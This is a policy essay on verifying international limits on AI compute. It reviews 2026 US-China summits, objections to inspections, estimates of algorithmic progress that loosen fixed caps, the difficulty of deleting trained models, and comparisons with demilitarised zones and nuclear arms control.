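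He also argues that the critics are inconsistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department required exporters of certain chips to screen their customers and submit the chips to outside testing, and he noticed no protests from the people who later attacked Plan A. Banks already track people's purchases, and AI companies already review some users' conversations. It may therefore be odd for the critics to object to Plan A in particular, but additional surveillance can still do harm even when some already exists.

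The comparison with medicines is persuasive about the burden on ordinary people but weaker on sovereignty, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy, whereas Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre. The strength of the objections also depends on the proposal. The MIRI draft treaty covers clusters of more than 16 chips and restricts research into better algorithms, relying partly on interviews and informants to enforce that restriction. A researcher who must account to the authorities for an idea has much more reason to complain of surveillance than a company that must register a data centre.

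Better verification could strengthen this objection, because critics who fear that the state will see too much have little reason to welcome more thorough monitoring. Monitors that reported only whether a site was complying would help, as would a threshold high enough to exempt small users.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. In Washington in September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

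The September summit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions, which are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, and on the day Xi returned home Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

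An incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not provide evidence for the claims made over it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who gave the example of AI agents that accidentally break into sensitive Chinese or American systems. He said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The article also quotes an investor who asked whether the two governments had defined an "incident" and decided who would answer the calls.

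The November summit in Shenzhen followed the same pattern. Three days before it, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, while Xi again called for cooperation on safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents their approaches as contrasting. But Trump later said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

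Trump's phrase about "globalist regulation" appeals to sovereignty, but his remark about trillions of dollars concerns cost, which compensation or a milder limit could in principle reduce. By the test, his position therefore looks more negotiable than the slogan suggests. Xi has spoken more favourably of safety measures, but his statements do not commit China to opening any data centre to inspectors. As far as the public record shows, neither government has offered the other's inspectors access to its chips.

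The only new restraint from Shenzhen was the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that it would not affect US-Chinese competition for AI supremacy, which may help explain why the two countries could agree on it. Neither government has published a way to check compliance, so the understanding requires no inspectors, exposes no secrets and does not require either side to give up chips. Few objections to a compute limit apply to it, but for the same reasons it does little to reassure a distrustful rival.

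Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold such talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

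### What better checks could answer

The table applies the test to the main objections.

| Objection | Would perfect checks answer it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will cheat | Yes, if the other side can respond | Chips and staff kept ready |
| Inspectors will steal secrets | Yes | Devices that both sides helped to build |
| The leader will lose its lead | No | Compensation, or a greater fear of the race |
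| Other countries will benefit | Partly | Bringing them into the deal |
| Foreign inspectors violate sovereignty | Partly, if fewer need to visit | Equal access for both sides |
| A limit denies the right to develop | No | A ceiling that leaves room to catch up |
| Tracking chips threatens liberty | Partly, but they could also make it worse | A high threshold and legal limits on use of the data |

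The objection U.S. officials state most openly is that the United States would lose its lead, and verification cannot resolve that. Better verification would matter more to a government that doubted its lead would last, because its main remaining fear would be cheating.

Better checks might remove more of the practical difficulty for Beijing. Methods that keep foreigners out of Chinese buildings and protect military secrets would answer much of a security-minded official's objections to inspections. They would not overcome objections to a ratio that kept China permanently behind, or persuade a Party that rejects outside judgement altogether.

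These answers are uncertain because neither government has had to respond to a serious offer. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of certain activities, allowing limited access to declared civilian clusters, and easing some export controls in return. The responses would be evidence of each side's motives. If China refused even a reciprocal visit to one civilian data centre, with visitors allowed only to count the chips, its fear of espionage would be a less convincing explanation. The same would be true of American complaints about Chinese cheating if Washington refused.

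## How limits on compute differ from limits on territory

A limit on compute needs different checks from a demilitarised zone and can fail in ways that a zone can't. A state can move chips to another building overnight, and better software lets the same chips do more, while the time needed to cross a strip of land changes little from year to year.

| | Demilitarised zone | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
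| What the parties restrict | Troops and weapons in one place | How many chips a state has, and what it does with them |
| A violation seen from outside | Soldiers, vehicles or bunkers | Often no visible change |
| Civilian use | Continues, and looks different from military use | Continues, often on the same chips |
| What inspectors learn | Little except whether the land is empty | Possibly commercial and military secrets |
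| Effect of time | Distances stay the same | A fixed cap allows more capability each year |
| Undoing a violation | Troops withdraw | Nobody can confirm that every copy of a model is gone |
| Source of warning | Time to cross the land | Time to build a cluster and train a model |

### What an inspector looks for

A patrol that finds an unauthorised tank in a demilitarised zone has found the violation itself. A cap on chips can work the same way. If inspectors count 12,000 chips in a hall declared to hold 10,000, they have found 2,000 too many. If the rule instead limits how chips are used, inspectors can't find a breach with such a simple count.

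Of the limits on compute, rules about where chips may be kept are the most like a demilitarised zone. A demilitarised zone bans weapons from a defined area, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, confines large clusters to listed buildings. A hidden cluster could therefore be in any other building. A patrol can cover a strip four kilometres wide, but nobody can search every warehouse in China or the United States.

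Both kinds of limit allow civilian activity to continue. Monitors in a demilitarised zone can ignore fishing boats because they don't look like warships, but civilian and military work at a data centre may share the same machines. Daley observes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Inspectors would also learn far more in a data centre than on empty land. According to Daley, they might discover how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, examine the hardware by hand and question employees. This access would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide, but it would also be useful for espionage.

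### A fixed cap allows more each year

Better training methods loosen any fixed cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

where $C_0$ is the amount needed today.

Nobody knows $r$ precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and compared their scores with the compute used in training. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. In February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver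 of AI progress*, Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with the true figure probably between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest of these central estimates, about sixtyfold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Training a model that needs $10^{25}$ FLOP today takes 10,000 chips 29 days at the speed and efficiency used earlier. The table shows how many of the same chips could train an equally capable model in 29 days three years from now.

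| Source of the estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Fall over three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 27-fold | 370 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 216-fold | 46 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 216,000-fold | Fewer than 1 |

Under the draft treaty's estimates, a cluster of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 would be seriously difficult to find. If the number of chips needed for the model in this example fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10,000 to below 100 in about two and a half years. If it fell threefold a year, this would take a little over four years.

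The same drift makes permitted training runs more powerful. Ho and colleagues estimate that models trained with a fixed amount of compute gain about 0.3 points a year on their scale, or 0.9 points over three years. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5, two OpenAI models released about 15 months apart.

#### Would a cap slow the drift?

These estimates come from years when developers were rapidly scaling up their training runs, and progress might be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from growth in compute, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If training runs stopped growing, these gains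 would largely stop too. However, the experiments went no higher than $10^{18}$ FLOP, so their results may not hold at the scale of a treaty threshold.

Ho thinks better training data may explain even more of the progress, and a cap on compute would do little to stop developers from improving their data. They can filter it more carefully, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. In an early case, the smaller model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute. If a treaty left existing large models in service, developers could use them to teach smaller ones for years unless the treaty also banned the practice.

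Negotiators could lower the cap on a schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to fall to about $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ in three years to keep capability constant. That is below the level at which the draft treaty begins to monitor training. The draft allows changes to its thresholds, and keeps the governing council small partly to make them easier. Egypt and Israel have also amended their limits in Sinai several times, but those changes mostly gave Egypt more freedom. Reductions in a compute threshold would probably be much harder to agree on, because each one would ban work that companies had been doing legally.

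### A trained model may be impossible to take back

If Egypt moves a tank too far east, it can order it back and observers can confirm within days that it has gone, but a state that trains a forbidden model may not convince anyone that the model is gone by deleting the file. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. The leading models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and regularly save snapshots. A developer with physical access to the hardware might extract another copy even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything else.

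Suppose, for illustration, that 20 copies exist and inspectors have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 20 is only 36% ($0.95^{20}$). Even if they did, they couldn't be sure that no other copies existed.

Barnett warns that after the breach, governments would have to watch every small group that could run the model, not just the large clusters, because a finished model needs so few chips.

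A surviving copy does not necessarily give its owner a lasting advantage. A model on a few chips can do only a little work at a time, so a cap on chips would still restrain a state that had kept a copy. Models also become outdated as others improve. Barnett worries most about a model that can do AI research, because even a modest number of copies might find better algorithms and so reduce the compute needed for the next violation. If the model lacks that ability, discovering the violation late might be harmful but not disastrous.

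Barnett, who works at MIRI, also sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could recover. He considers weak enforcement and a refusal to admit inspectors reversible, losing track of chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He concludes that governments should act early, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. That makes sense if such a model is close, but it also means imposing limits before there is clear evidence that they are needed.

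### Distance, training time and warning

Distance offers no protection against a model, because it can be sent across a border as quickly as any other file. The warning has to come earlier, while the violator is still building its cluster or training the model on it. The table applies the timing condition to a zone as wide as Sinai and to a cluster of 10,000 chips, using invented times for detection and response.

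| | Zone 200 km wide | Cluster of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the violator does | Drives tanks across at 15 km an hour | Trains a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Breakout time | 13 hours | 290 days |
| Time to detect | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Time to respond | 6 hours, to move aircraft and border troops | 180 days, to restart its own training |
| Time to spare | 6 hours | 96 days |

Both limits give the rival enough time to respond, and the limit on the cluster seems to leave far more to spare. But the zone's margin will be much the same next year, whereas the cluster's depends on the number of chips and the quality of the software. With 100,000 chips, the training run would take only 29 days, far less than the 194 days the rival would need to detect it and respond. Adding chips to a cluster therefore has the same effect as narrowing a zone. If better software cut the compute needed sixfold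 each year, the original cluster's 96-day margin would disappear within three months. After three years, that cluster could train an equally capable model in about 32 hours, which is not much longer than an army needs to cross Sinai.

Whether the limit is on territory or compute, a defender can get earlier warning by watching for preparations. Israel used its surveillance station in Sinai to look for an Egyptian build-up before any tank moved. The equivalent for compute is watching for data centre construction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites about four months as the fastest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, and 12 months as the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt. If a cap left a state with too few chips for a forbidden training run, its breakout would take longer by at least some of this construction time. Build times could shorten,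 though, particularly if better algorithms made smaller sites sufficient.

A state might also gather chips that were already doing civilian work. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring a country's "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to take over computing capacity until that capacity is ready. They argue that a state which believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike first. Under a rule on use, a country would therefore be less threatening if its chips were scattered than if they were in a single cluster, although scattered chips would be harder to monitor.

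Sometimes there may be no training run to detect. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities just by using more compute for each answer.

#### When both sides comply but keep adding chips

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but let their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After one year of honest compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have many more chips with which to close the same gap in capability.

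As the time shrinks, monitors have to be quicker. In Gan's example, the threat of detection deters cheating if

$$m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}$$

where $w$ is the time in months that the other country has to respond, and $m$ is the rate per month at which monitors would discover a secret project. The required rate is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. The pause is worth enough to each country to pay for a rate of only 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

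These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence on how much governments value the things at stake. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss in itself, even though in the main example the original leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ended. But the mechanism is plausible, and it supports capping the number of chips as well as restricting their use. The problem would be severe under Plan A, the scenario that lets chip stocks grow enormously.

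### Where compute is easier to limit

Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment and memory they depend on, whereas a state can recruit soldiers in any town. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a secret alternative to this supply chain is unlikely to appear soon.

A limit on compute may deprive people of useful AI, but because nobody lives in a data centre, it doesn't change who polices their streets. The proposed zone in Donetsk, by contrast, would leave whole towns under an uncertain authority.

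A limit on compute also does not change borders. The United States and China could each limit their chips without recognising a conquest or giving up a claim to land. Taiwan is an awkward exception because inspectors would need access to its factories and Beijing claims the island.

If a rival's chips ran only with a renewable licence, whoever issued the licence could stop them remotely, which no government can do to a rival's tanks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable because a state that broke it would find it harder to build a large lead. This argument assumes that nobody has secretly compromised the verification equipment.

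### Countries outside the agreement

A compute limit between two states can fail because of what a third state does, whereas a zone between two armies mostly concerns the states on either side. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without anyone else, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft predicts that the two powers would have enough influence to bring in nearly every other country, with sanctions for those that refuse.

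*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a similar danger when it discusses how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. In its main scenario, a country outside the agreement starts far behind, then buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and roughly catches up with the leading members. The members would then need time to react, and three months' notice would be too short to finish a new data centre, even at the fastest speed so far. The two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty would leave plenty of time to build one, but might keep a state in an agreement that no longer protected it.

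Countries that host data centres for foreign customers also complicate limits on compute. A soldier in a demilitarised zone usually wears his own country's uniform, but a chip in Malaysia may be used by a customer in China. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, although most are still in the United States. He recommends restricting direct sales to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from a few large data centres instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but they would have to rely more on the data centres' records to learn who was using the chips. The host country would also have to agree to the inspections, and under Plan A, Mongolia and Canada would have to accept much greater risks.

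### Weapons and materials as a closer comparison

One objection to this comparison is that caps on weapons or nuclear material are a much closer precedent than demilitarised zones. This is largely right for a limit on the number of chips. The total work that centrifuges or chips can do is the number of machines multiplied by their speed and running time, so negotiators might cap chips for the same reason that the Iran deal capped centrifuges.

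The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to what enrichment and computing produce. The laws of physics fix how much uranium-235 a given bomb design needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If the 25 kg benchmark that nuclear inspectors now use fell sixfold a year, it would be about 116 grams in three years. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, whereas each additional bomb needs as much uranium as the first. Enrichment plants do one job for a small industry, while chips serve much of the economy, which on Vaynman and Volpe's scales makes intrusive inspections harder for a state to tolerate.

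In one respect, a rule on how chips are used is still closer to a territorial zone than to a weapons cap. Under a weapons cap, a state gives up or never builds the forbidden items. Egypt kept its tanks under the 1979 treaty and agreed only on where it would put them. Similarly, a company that accepted a ban on large training runs would keep its chips and agree only on what it would do with them. Both owners keep the means to break their promise, but Egypt would first have to move its tanks across the desert, while the company could use its chips where they are.
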